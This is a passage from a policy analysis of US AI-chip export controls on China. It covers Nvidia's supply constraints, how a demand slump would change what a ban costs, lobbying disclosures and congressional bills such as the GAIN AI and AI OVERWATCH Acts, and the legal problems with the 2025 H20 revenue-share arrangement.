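With 110 orders the company still has more than it can fill, yet the ban costs it ten sales. Orders from outside China have to fill the factory on their own before a ban is free. If C is capacity, E is orders from elsewhere and K is Chinese orders, the number of sales lost is

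min(C, E + K) − min(C, E)

The loss can never exceed K, however bad the slump.

Two things could make the loss per chip larger than the $75 margin. If the company has already promised to buy the parts for 100 chips, it can't save the $25 by making fewer, so it loses the full $100 on each unsold chip. If it cuts prices to find buyers for the surplus, it also earns less on all its other chips.

The example also assumes the chips are all the same. The H20 had few other buyers, so Nvidia had to write it down during an AI boom. ASML has a similar problem with the DUV machines that Chinese factories use to make ordinary chips.

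### How large the shortage is

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* in August 2026, Colette Kress put spending by the five largest cloud companies at nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. About half of Nvidia's data centre business comes from other buyers, such as smaller cloud companies, governments and start-ups, and sales to them were growing faster.

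Nvidia also gave its first forecast for a whole year ahead. Customers' plans implied that its sales would double in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, but it expected to have enough supply for growth of only about 70 percent. That was still $100 billion more revenue than analysts had expected, as Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, reported. On 1 December Kress put the figure at about 75 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). (Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and the board reinstated him later that month.)

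Nvidia's forecasts exclude sales of data centre processors to China, so orders from elsewhere fill its capacity. By the test above, a ban on accelerator sales to China costs it little at present, as long as it can use that capacity to make chips for other customers.

After the US rule of November 2026 extended licensing to parts of Southeast Asia, Nvidia reportedly stopped delivering servers to four countries there, according to *US-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten. A few days later, Kress confirmed the growth forecast and said demand still exceeded supply. Nvidia evidently expects to sell those servers elsewhere or get licences for them. It is too early for its accounts to show either.

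### Packaging, memory and power

When asked in August to rank the causes of the shortage, Huang said the entire supply chain was running at full capacity. The causes matter for a ban because exporters can more easily sell the barred chips elsewhere if chips are scarce than if buyers lack places to put them.

Advanced packaging is one limit on supply. Nearly all leading accelerators need CoWoS, TSMC's main advanced packaging process. Nvidia is paying for more capacity at two other packaging companies, Amkor and SPIL, and has ordered more substrates, the boards on which the packages sit. It expects one Taiwanese supplier, Kinsus, to start production under its new agreement in the second half of 2027 and to reach the planned capacity in the third quarter of 2028. The added capacity is therefore one to two years away, and it will arrive even if demand has fallen by then.

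High-bandwidth memory is even scarcer. Kress said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go higher in 2027, mainly because of the AI boom. She expected Nvidia's gross margin to slip from 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent by the end of the fiscal year. By July, Nvidia had promised to buy $160 billion of memory to secure supplies, more than half of its supply commitments at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron lose little by refusing Chinese buyers of this memory while the shortage lasts, because Nvidia will buy what they don't sell to China.

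A shortage of electric power could make the lost sales harder to replace. Huang said companies now have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years before they install any chips. If cloud companies have run out of powered buildings, they can't use more accelerators, and a chip barred from China may have no other buyer. Data centres in China use China's own power supply, so sales there would add to total sales.

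A shortage of power also makes old chips harder to resell. Nvidia says it earned about $18 billion in revenue per gigawatt of data centre capacity filled with Hopper products such as the H200, and that the figure is about $40 billion for Vera Rubin, its newest system. Customers accept the higher price because they get far more computing from the same electricity, so a company with a fixed amount of power has little reason to use it on H200s.

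### Whether chips for China take capacity from other buyers

Critics of the sales, including supporters of the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority, argue that every H20 or H200 made for China uses capacity that American customers need. Nvidia disputed this in September 2025, saying that selling the H20 had no effect on its ability to supply other products and that it could fill every order for the H100 and H200 without delay.

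If selling H200s to China crowds out American buyers, as critics argue, Nvidia loses almost nothing when Washington blocks the sales, because the same capacity would make chips for someone else. If Nvidia is right that it doesn't, the blocked sales are a real loss. An official who accepts the critics' argument should therefore also discount Nvidia's complaints about the cost of a ban.

The production steps overlap more than Nvidia's statement suggests.

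| | H20 and H200 | Blackwell Ultra | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC process | 5 nm family | 5 nm family | 3 nm, with some 5 nm |
| Packaging | Older type of CoWoS | Newer type of CoWoS | Newer type of CoWoS |
| High-bandwidth memory | HBM3 (H20), HBM3E (H200) | HBM3E | HBM4 |

The two types of CoWoS are different processes, which supports Nvidia's case. But Huang said in January 2025 that the company would convert capacity from the older type to the newer one, so keeping a line open for Hopper chips means not converting it. Hopper's processor manufacture overlaps most with Blackwell's, and the overlap should shrink as customers move to Vera Rubin.

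The critics' best argument is about memory. An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM3E, about half as much as a Blackwell Ultra, so the 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported waiting in Hong Kong contain about as much memory as 300,000 Blackwell Ultras. The newer chip uses taller stacks, so the finished memory isn't interchangeable, but the same few factories make it for both. Even HBM4 competes for space in the memory makers' plants.

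Whether sales to China displace other sales also depends on when the chips were made. The H20s that Nvidia already had in stock when the US eased its restrictions in 2025 did not reduce supply for other customers. H200s made in 2026 use scarce parts. Nvidia said its Hopper shipments that summer earned less than its average margin, so if they displaced newer chips one for one, it gave up profit. Either the displacement was smaller than that, or Nvidia accepted some lost profit to keep its Chinese customers.

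Other customers would probably not have bought the H200s. Nvidia sold about $2 billion of Hopper products worldwide in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, and almost none of that was H20s. A year later it sold $2.4 billion of H200s to China alone. To sell those chips elsewhere, it would have had to double the remaining demand for an ageing product line. If a ban comes early enough, a company can use the capacity to make something else, but if the chips are already finished, it has to sell them at a discount.

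### What could end the shortage

Nvidia CFO Colette Kress told investors on 1 December that no data showed the big cloud companies' AI spending peaking in 2027 or 2028, according to 新浪网's *英伟达CFO：没有证据表明AI开支正在见顶* (2026). But chip companies have usually been busiest just before a slump.

Some of the largest customers are investing more cash than their businesses bring in. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow. Both are profitable and can borrow, but borrowing gives lenders a say in how long the spending continues.

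AI developers such as OpenAI depend more heavily on outside money, some of which comes from Nvidia. The company has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It has also offered up to $105 billion in credit support for an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*, and promised some smaller cloud companies a minimum income on part of their capacity. Critics call this circular financing because Nvidia's money comes back to it as sales. The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) calculated that Nvidia's customers were taking 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed it $63 billion.

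Kress replied that the risk was limited because customers relying on Nvidia's balance sheet would provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, and Nvidia could move their chips to other users if they failed. But in a general slump, Nvidia would lose sales, pay out on its guarantees and struggle to find other users for the chips, all at once. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

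Customers are also designing their own chips, including OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which Nvidia has invested in, as an analyst pointed out on the August call. Huang answered that such chips mostly serve one company and one task, while Nvidia's run any model in any data centre. If he is wrong, the loss will fall mainly on Nvidia, because TSMC and the memory makers can supply the replacements. Within a coalition, the United States could then face pressure to sell to outsiders while Taiwan and South Korea faced none.

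Shortages also exaggerate demand. Customers who expect to receive only part of what they order tend to order more than they need, then cancel when supply improves. Many kinds of chips were scarce in 2021, but by 2023 there was a glut of memory. Micron's revenue halved in a year, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, because prices collapsed, and it sold its products for less than they cost to make. When demand for Nvidia's gaming chips fell in 2022, its gross margin dropped from 65.5 to 43.5 percent in a single quarter, after charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for unsold stock.

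A repeat would be much more expensive. Nvidia's supply commitments were $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha, a provider of company data, and have since grown almost eightfold, to $390 billion. Memory makers bore this kind of loss in 2023, but Nvidia would now bear part of it under its long-term memory contracts. That would also concentrate the pressure for new markets on Nvidia and Washington.

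### How far demand would have to fall

A rough calculation from Nvidia's forecasts suggests that demand will exceed supply in fiscal 2028. If Nvidia meets its target for the current quarter, its fiscal 2027 revenue will be about $424 billion. Growth of 75 percent would raise supply to about $741 billion in fiscal 2028, while customers who wanted twice as much as this year would order $847 billion. The doubling is Nvidia's August estimate, and applying it to the higher revenue now expected may overstate demand.

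On these figures, demand outside China could fall 12.5 percent short of customers' plans before Nvidia had any spare supply. After that, each further dollar of shortfall would be a dollar of sales Nvidia could have made in China, up to the size of the Chinese market. If that market is worth $50 billion a year, which is Huang's estimate and probably an upper limit, the ban would cost Nvidia the full amount once demand was about 18 percent short. At the gross margin of 72 to 73 percent that Nvidia expects, the lost gross profit would be about $36 billion a year, or more if Nvidia had already paid for the parts.

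A shortfall of 18 percent would still leave Nvidia's sales more than 60 percent higher than this year, so China could matter again without a crash in its sales. If the five largest cloud companies held their spending at $800 billion in 2027 instead of raising it to $1.3 trillion, their orders might be 38 percent below plan. They provide about half of demand, so the total would be about 19 percent short even if every other customer doubled its purchases. Losing about three-fifths of the business that depends on Nvidia's own balance sheet would be enough to use up the first 12.5 percent.

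Sales to China couldn't make up for a severe slump in Nvidia's other markets. If worldwide demand outside China stayed at this year's $424 billion, Nvidia would have over $300 billion of unsold supply, and China would absorb at most about a sixth of it. Chinese companies might be cutting back too. Exporters would probably still lobby harder, because a policy change that opens a $50 billion market is easier to win than an economic recovery.

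In the inequality given earlier, a slump raises V, the profit that exporters would make from selling. It may also raise w, the weight the government gives that profit, if chip companies are laying off staff. The security value of denying chips needn't rise to match. Governments that promise today to withhold chips for decades are doing so when it costs them least. A state deciding whether to join an agreement should therefore ask whether those governments would have kept the promise in a year like 2023.

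The MIRI draft's limit on total chip production would reduce this danger. If members kept production well below what their own customers wanted, chipmakers would have few spare chips to sell to outsiders, even in a mild downturn.

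## What lobbying records show

Nvidia spent $640,000 on lobbying the US government in 2024 and nearly $5 million in 2025, even though the AI boom more than made up for its lost sales in China. US law requires companies to disclose this spending, so researchers can track how hard exporters have pushed against the controls, but it is much harder to tell what their lobbying achieved.

### What companies have to disclose

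The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that employ lobbyists to file a report every quarter. A report lists the total spent, the subjects and bills lobbied on, the agencies and chambers of Congress contacted, and the lobbyists' names and previous government jobs. It doesn't have to include the company's position on a bill, the officials its lobbyists spoke to, or how much the company spent on each subject.

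Nvidia (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. That total covers trade, energy, labour and competition, the computer industry, and defence, so it doesn't show how much went on chip exports. The company named bills only under trade: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the defence bill for fiscal 2027. The first three would tighten controls on AI chips. On trade, Nvidia's lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury Departments, the National Security Council and two other White House offices.

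Nvidia listed five lobbyists. Two had worked in the first Trump administration, and two others had worked for Democratic members of Congress. Neither Jensen Huang nor Tim Teter, the general counsel, was on the list. The law doesn't require a company to name someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying, so a chief executive can meet the president repeatedly without appearing in any report.

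The totals are also less exact than they look, because companies can use either the disclosure law's definition of lobbying or the tax code's. Nvidia used the tax code's, which includes some state-level lobbying and appeals to the public but covers fewer federal officials.

### Nvidia's budget and other companies'

Nvidia spent little on lobbying in the first two years of the controls, when it could still sell modified chips in China. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counts $6.19 million in Nvidia lobbying since December 2022. The company spent $4.95 million of that in 2025, about four times as much as in the previous two years combined. That year the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a new president took office, and Washington stopped sales of the H20. Any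 of these could explain the increase.

Nvidia's lobbying spending has since stayed at the same level, averaging about $1.24 million a quarter in 2025, then reaching $1.29 million and $1.25 million in the first two quarters of 2026. The table compares Nvidia with some of its largest customers and two AI developers. Most of the 2025 figures come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026), which reports Bloomberg's count, but OpenAI's figure is from Issue One and Anthropic's is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The quarterly figures are from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

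| Company | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29m | $5.99m |
| Amazon | $17.89m | $4.36m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10m | $3.57m |
| Microsoft | $9.36m | $2.69m |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | $1.25m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $1.97m |
| OpenAI | $2.99m | $1.2m |

Estimates of the same company's lobbying spending can differ. Issue One puts Alphabet's 2025 spending at $16.62 million, a quarter more than Bloomberg does, though the two almost agree on Nvidia. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent from the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the figures in the table add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have added fees reported by outside lobbying firms, which the companies' own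 totals may already include.

Among chip companies, AMD also raised its lobbying budget in 2025, while Intel and Qualcomm cut theirs substantially. Washington stopped exports of Nvidia's and AMD's China-specific accelerators that year, so the increases came from the companies with the most to recover. ASML's US reports cover only part of its lobbying, because the Dutch government issues most of its export licences. The Semiconductor Industry Association lobbies for many companies, and its reports can't show whose priorities it is pursuing.

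The association's role matters because Nvidia's influence there doesn't count towards Nvidia's own lobbying total. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), Teter, a longtime member of the association's board, helped direct the association's lobbying as part of a nearly $10.5 million effort to keep technology sales to China open. CBS News' sources said he spoke to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day. The dollar figure is doubtful, because Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, found $4.97 million in spending by Nvidia's own team in 2025 and couldn't trace $3.7 million of CBS News' total in the public reports.

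Even $10.5 million would be a small expense for Nvidia, which kept at least $1.2 billion of gross profit, after the US tariff, on the licensed chips it sold to China in the quarter to October 2026. If a year of lobbying at the 2025 rate raised the chance of one such quarter by a single percentage point, the expected gain would be $12 million, more than twice the cost. A company in that position has a financial reason to lobby even if it expects to fail nearly every time, so the size of its budget is almost no evidence of how well lobbying works.

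### Influence outside the reports

On 3 December 2025, Huang met Donald Trump and held a separate closed-door meeting with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat and a critic of Nvidia, complained in a 2026 statement published by the committee that he had dined privately with Republican senators after declining to testify in public.

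Huang testified on 3 December 2026, exactly a year after the closed-door meeting. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked him about a fundraising dinner with Trump at Mar-a-Lago, the president's Florida club, that reportedly cost $1 million a plate. Huang confirmed he had been at Mar-a-Lago. Van Hollen also said Nvidia had given $25 million towards the ballroom Trump is building at the White House (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). If Van Hollen's figure is right, that gift was five times what Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025.

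Officials also approached Nvidia. Huang told the senators that Trump had called him twice during his brief absence as chief executive in November 2026. Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to Nvidia's board to reassure it about Huang's return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). The calls are good evidence that the administration valued Huang, but they don't show that it changed any chip policy for him. The hearing also showed the limits of such access, since the committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

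Nvidia formed a federal political action committee in August 2026 (Lee 2026, *Nvidia forms PAC to expand Washington lobbying*). Such committees collect voluntary donations from employees and use them to give up to $5,000 per candidate per election. Nvidia told its staff that Congress's decisions in the coming years could substantially affect the AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*.

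Nvidia also campaigned in public. In autumn 2025, when Republican senators proposed new limits on chip sales, the company attacked the proposal as the work of "AI doomers", a mocking name for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. It linked them to the political left and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded work on AI risks. This annoyed some Republicans, who had presented the measure as a way to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones.

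In terms of the earlier inequality, Nvidia was trying to lower the government's estimate of D, the security value of denying chips, by discrediting some of the people who thought it was high. The tactic was poorly suited to fighting the 2025 bill, because its sponsors mostly argued from rivalry with China. A treaty like the MIRI draft would be more vulnerable, because its case for refusing chips to outsiders rests on the belief that superintelligence is dangerous, which Nvidia was ridiculing.

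### How the GAIN AI Act failed

The GAIN AI Act, introduced by Republican Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Its supporters tried to pass it as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Nvidia, which argued that it wasn't depriving American customers of chips, opposed the act, and the White House also lobbied against it. Microsoft and Amazon supported it because it would have put them ahead of buyers in the embargoed countries. Congressional negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025, according to *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by TTNews.

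Amazon and Microsoft together spent more than five times as much as Nvidia did on lobbying that year, on all subjects, but they lost. Nvidia had the support of the White House, which they lacked. Yet the headline credits Nvidia's lobbying, Issue One claims that the technology companies' spending "paid off", and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* says that big spenders were rewarded.

The White House had its own reasons for opposing the bill. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had repeatedly argued that selling more American chips to China would extend US technological leadership. The bill would also have limited the administration's freedom to license sales, and presidents usually dislike such limits. Nvidia may have helped persuade Sacks and Trump, but it's impossible to tell from the public record whether a company changed officials' minds or found officials who already agreed with it.

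Huang's visit is also weak evidence that lobbying changed the outcome. Lawmakers had already kept the measure out by the time Bloomberg Law published *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025), at 12:50 p.m. Washington time on the day he met Trump and the senators. His meetings that day probably made little difference, though earlier ones may have.

A year later Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and accused him of now claiming to support it. Huang said he didn't recall the comment. The $5 million matches Nvidia's total reported lobbying spending for 2025, on all subjects. Nvidia's own team had five lobbyists in early 2026, so the dozens would have to include people from outside firms.

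### The bills of 2026

After the defeat, supporters of tighter controls turned to other bills. The table gives their position on 4 December 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Who took sides | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced AI chips | For: Banks, Microsoft, Amazon. Against: Nvidia, the White House | Negotiators left it out of the defence bill in December 2025 |
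| SAFE Act | Write the existing limits on AI chip sales to China into law | For: lawmakers who had backed GAIN AI | Not among the bills chosen for the fiscal 2027 defence package |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign users reach over the internet | Nvidia lobbied on it without disclosing a position | Similar provisions are now part of the AI OVERWATCH Act |
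| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and let Congress block other licences | For: Banks, Warren. Against: Nvidia and AMD, reportedly | Congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the defence package |

Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

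This time the effort seems to have failed, at least so far. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act to the defence package, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that lawmakers could release the text within days. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that Scott had not signalled support before.

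Nvidia's spending barely changed between the two attempts, yet the results look likely to be opposite. The politics changed much more. By December 2026 Congress was investigating chip smuggling and Huang's undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Scott opened the hearing by declaring that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Such a scandal can do far more to deter politicians from siding with an exporter than a few million dollars of lobbying can do to persuade them. Negotiators could still drop the provisions, as they did with GAIN AI at the same stage a year earlier.

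Lobbying may change what a bill covers even if it can't stop the bill. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of being banned from doing so. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop sales of Blackwell chips but leave the older H200 to case-by-case licensing. Under the same bill, Congress would have 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. No public evidence shows who secured these concessions.

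The ban on Blackwell sales would also be fairly short, and exporters would have a fixed date to prepare for, unlike under the 1999 satellite rules.

### The lobby for tighter controls

Nvidia's opponents spend heavily on lobbying. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and publicly supports strict chip controls on China, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Nvidia's $1.25 million. OpenAI spent slightly less than Nvidia, but the two developers together spent more than twice as much as the chipmaker. Anthropic spent $3.5 million in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025.

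These totals overstate lobbying for chip controls. Axios reports that OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy, but not on export controls. Anthropic did list export controls, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed controls on Anthropic's own models, which forced it to take them offline and negotiate. Anthropic therefore probably did some of its lobbying that quarter to get restrictions on its own products lifted, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

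Microsoft and Amazon backed the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia was working hard to defeat, even though they are among Nvidia's largest customers. They wanted earlier access to scarce chips, so they would have less reason to support export restrictions once the shortage ended.

The MIRI draft treaty's limits on chip production and AI development would also restrict Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, and some of them might join the chipmakers in opposing it.

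## The H20 ban, its reversal and the 15 percent revenue share

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China, and in July it promised to let sales resume. The dates of the decisions and later testimony to Congress help narrow down the reasons for the change, though lobbying records can't explain it. The government also backed away from two other controls that year, one on AI chips worldwide and one on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and none of the three controls lasted four months.

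| Control | Start | Retreat | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | BIS published it on 15 January 2025 | BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce it | 118 |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | Officials notified Nvidia on 9 April | Nvidia announced on 14 July that it would get licences | 96 |
| Affiliates rule | BIS published it on 30 September | BIS suspended it on 10 November | 41 |

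### The April notice and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

US officials told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, according to Nvidia (2025). They notified the company directly instead of publishing a rule. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. According to Mobile World Live, officials said they required the licence because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. They said the requirement would last indefinitely.

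The AI Diffusion Rule was by then three months old. BIS had published it in the last week of the Biden administration to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The rule exempted 18 partners, shut out countries such as China and Russia, and put everyone else in a middle tier. Each middle-tier country could import roughly 50,000 advanced accelerators over three years, or more if its government signed a security agreement with Washington. Of all the American controls, this came closest to the bargain an AI treaty would offer, because a country could get more chips by accepting conditions.

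Most countries disliked the tier they were placed in. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the middle tier, and the European Commission objected publicly as soon as the rule came out. Nvidia called the licensing system "complex and burdensome". On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would replace the rule. That week President Trump was visiting the Gulf, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle tier, were negotiating to buy very large numbers of Nvidia chips. The caps never took effect, so the rule did not cost exporters any sales.

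BIS left the abandoned rule on the books for another 18 months. According to Morrison Foerster, companies couldn't be sure during that time which parts still applied, since some had only restated earlier guidance. In November 2026 BIS removed most of the rule but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. It also required licenses for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, citing the risk that chips would be diverted to China. All five had been in the abandoned rule's middle tier, so Washington restored part of the system it had dropped, though buyers with American parent companies are exempt.

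### The promise of July and the bargain of August

Jensen Huang met Trump on 10 July 2025, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) described this as a quiet reversal. Officials kept the licence requirement and only promised to approve applications, so they could restore the ban just as easily.

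Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and the Financial Times reported two days later that the Commerce Department had begun issuing licences. Fortune dates the first licences to July, but Nvidia's filings date them to August. On 11 August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20 percent of the revenue in return and that Huang had talked him down to 15. AMD would pay the same share of its MI308 revenue. The next day the White House press secretary said the Commerce Department was still working out how the arrangement would work and whether it was legal.

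Nvidia never described the revenue share as an agreement in its filings. Later that August it wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 percent but had published no regulation requiring it, as Capital Brief reported. By May 2026 it described the expectation as 15 percent "or more", and there was still no regulation.

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a fuller account under oath to two House committees on 2 December 2026. He testified that he had told the administration Nvidia would not pay because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing", according to News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026), which relayed a report by the broadcaster MS NOW. His account and Trump's can both be true if Huang accepted the figure in conversation and Nvidia's lawyers later refused to carry it out. Teter also had a reason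 to stress the refusal, since a payment without legal authority would embarrass both the company and the government. He said he had not read the instructions about his testimony that the White House had sent his lawyers.

### What the companies sold, and who paid

By then Beijing had made the licences nearly worthless. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the H20 contained security flaws. Nvidia attributes the suspicion to bills in Congress that would have required tracking features in exported chips. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. In September China's competition authority made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions of an earlier takeover by selling Chinese customers products weakened to comply with US law. The National (2025) cited reports that China had blocked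 H20 imports altogether, and Nvidia denied that its chips had "kill switches and backdoors".

Press reports put the price of an H20 at $12,000 to $15,000. At those prices, the $60 million or so of H20s that Nvidia sold under the August licences would be 4,000 to 5,000 chips, and the $4.6 billion it sold in the quarter when the ban began would be more than 300,000. The government's 15 percent share of the licensed sales would have been about $9 million.

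AMD sold more, and 15 percent of its $390 million of MI308 sales would be about $58 million. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December 2025 that the company was ready to pay the charge. Teter could speak only for Nvidia, and News Made Clear points out that even his refusal does not establish whether any money was paid. The administration never wrote the payment into a regulation. If the Treasury collected anything, it probably came from AMD and amounted to tens of millions of dollars.

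### The case against a charge on exports

The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The southern states, which depended on crop exports, insisted on this clause in 1787 because they feared that a northern majority in Congress would tax their trade. The Supreme Court has read the clause strictly in two modern decisions.

In *United States v. IBM* (1996), IBM sought a refund of the federal tax on premiums it had paid foreign insurers to cover its shipments abroad. The government argued that the tax should be allowed because it applied to many kinds of insurance and did not single out exports. The Court held that Congress may not tax goods in the course of export, even if it taxes everything else in the same way. A charge that applied only to chips bound for China would be a much plainer violation than the one IBM challenged.

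*United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) concerned a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports, which the government defended as a fee for harbour maintenance. A unanimous Court accepted that exporters can be charged for services they use but held that this charge was a tax, because the value of a cargo is a poor measure of how much a ship uses a harbour. The same reasoning would count against the 15 percent share. Licensing officials would have done much the same work whether the government received $9 million on Nvidia's actual sales or $750 million on the $5 billion that Nvidia had hoped to ship in one quarter.

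A second objection is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues licences, forbids any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application. This prohibition is harder to avoid than the constitutional rule because it applies wherever the goods are shipped from and whether or not the charge counts as a tax. Teter made the more basic objection that the government needs a law to demand money from a company, and nobody had named one.

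Defenders of the arrangement could argue that the payment was voluntary, since anyone may give money to the US Treasury and a company may decide that market access is worth a share of its sales. But Trump had described the payment as a condition of his approval, and the Supreme Court has been suspicious of such exchanges. In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a case about building permits in Florida, it held that officials may not use their power over a permit to extract money unrelated to the project's effects. That case rested on property rights, so it would be only an analogy here. Teter's testimony also weakens the defence, because a company that refuses to pay is hardly giving money voluntarily.

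The better defence rests on where the chips are made. TSMC makes the H20's processor in Taiwan, other companies assemble the finished product in Asia, and it can travel to China without entering the United States. The constitutional ban covers goods exported "from any State". Washington can claim control over such chips through the foreign direct product rule and still argue that they are not exports from California or Texas. This argument might well have won on the constitutional question, but it doesn't address the ban on licence fees or the lack of legal authority for the revenue share.

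According to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026), Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Teter had warned that the payment lacked a legal basis. Meeks said officials then devised a 25 percent tariff. The tariff applies to the H200, which has to pass through the United States for inspection on its way to China, so the government can charge it as an import. The administration took about five months to move from the legally doubtful payment to a charge with a firmer legal basis.

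### Why nobody sued

IBM and United States Shoe went to court to get back money they had paid. If Nvidia paid nothing, it had nothing to recover, and refusing to pay was cheaper than suing. AMD may have had a refund to claim, but suing would have meant fighting the officials who decided whether it could go on selling. For either company, keeping 85 percent of the revenue from a licensed sale was better than getting none.

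Other people had little chance of getting a court to hear a challenge. Federal courts require a plaintiff to show a concrete injury, and taxpayers who merely object to the government's conduct usually can't. The Supreme Court applied the same principle to individual members of Congress in 1997. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts licensing decisions from the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies, although constitutional claims may still be possible. Because BIS published no regulation, a challenger would also have had no text to contest. Congressional committees had to establish the basic facts instead, and did so 16 months after the announcement.

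The legal limits therefore did little to protect the ban. They may have kept the government from collecting its share of the revenue, but nobody could use them to stop the sales. A treaty that forbade members to profit from sales to outsiders would have the same problem unless it gave someone other than the exporter, such as another member government, the right to complain.

### Four explanations of the reversal

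Both summer decisions came within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump, so Nvidia's lobbying may have influenced them. But Huang had attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago in early April, and it did not keep the H20 on sale. NPR reported on 9 April that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the chip after that dinner, yet officials notified Nvidia of the restriction on 9 April too. Something other than access to Trump therefore probably changed before July.

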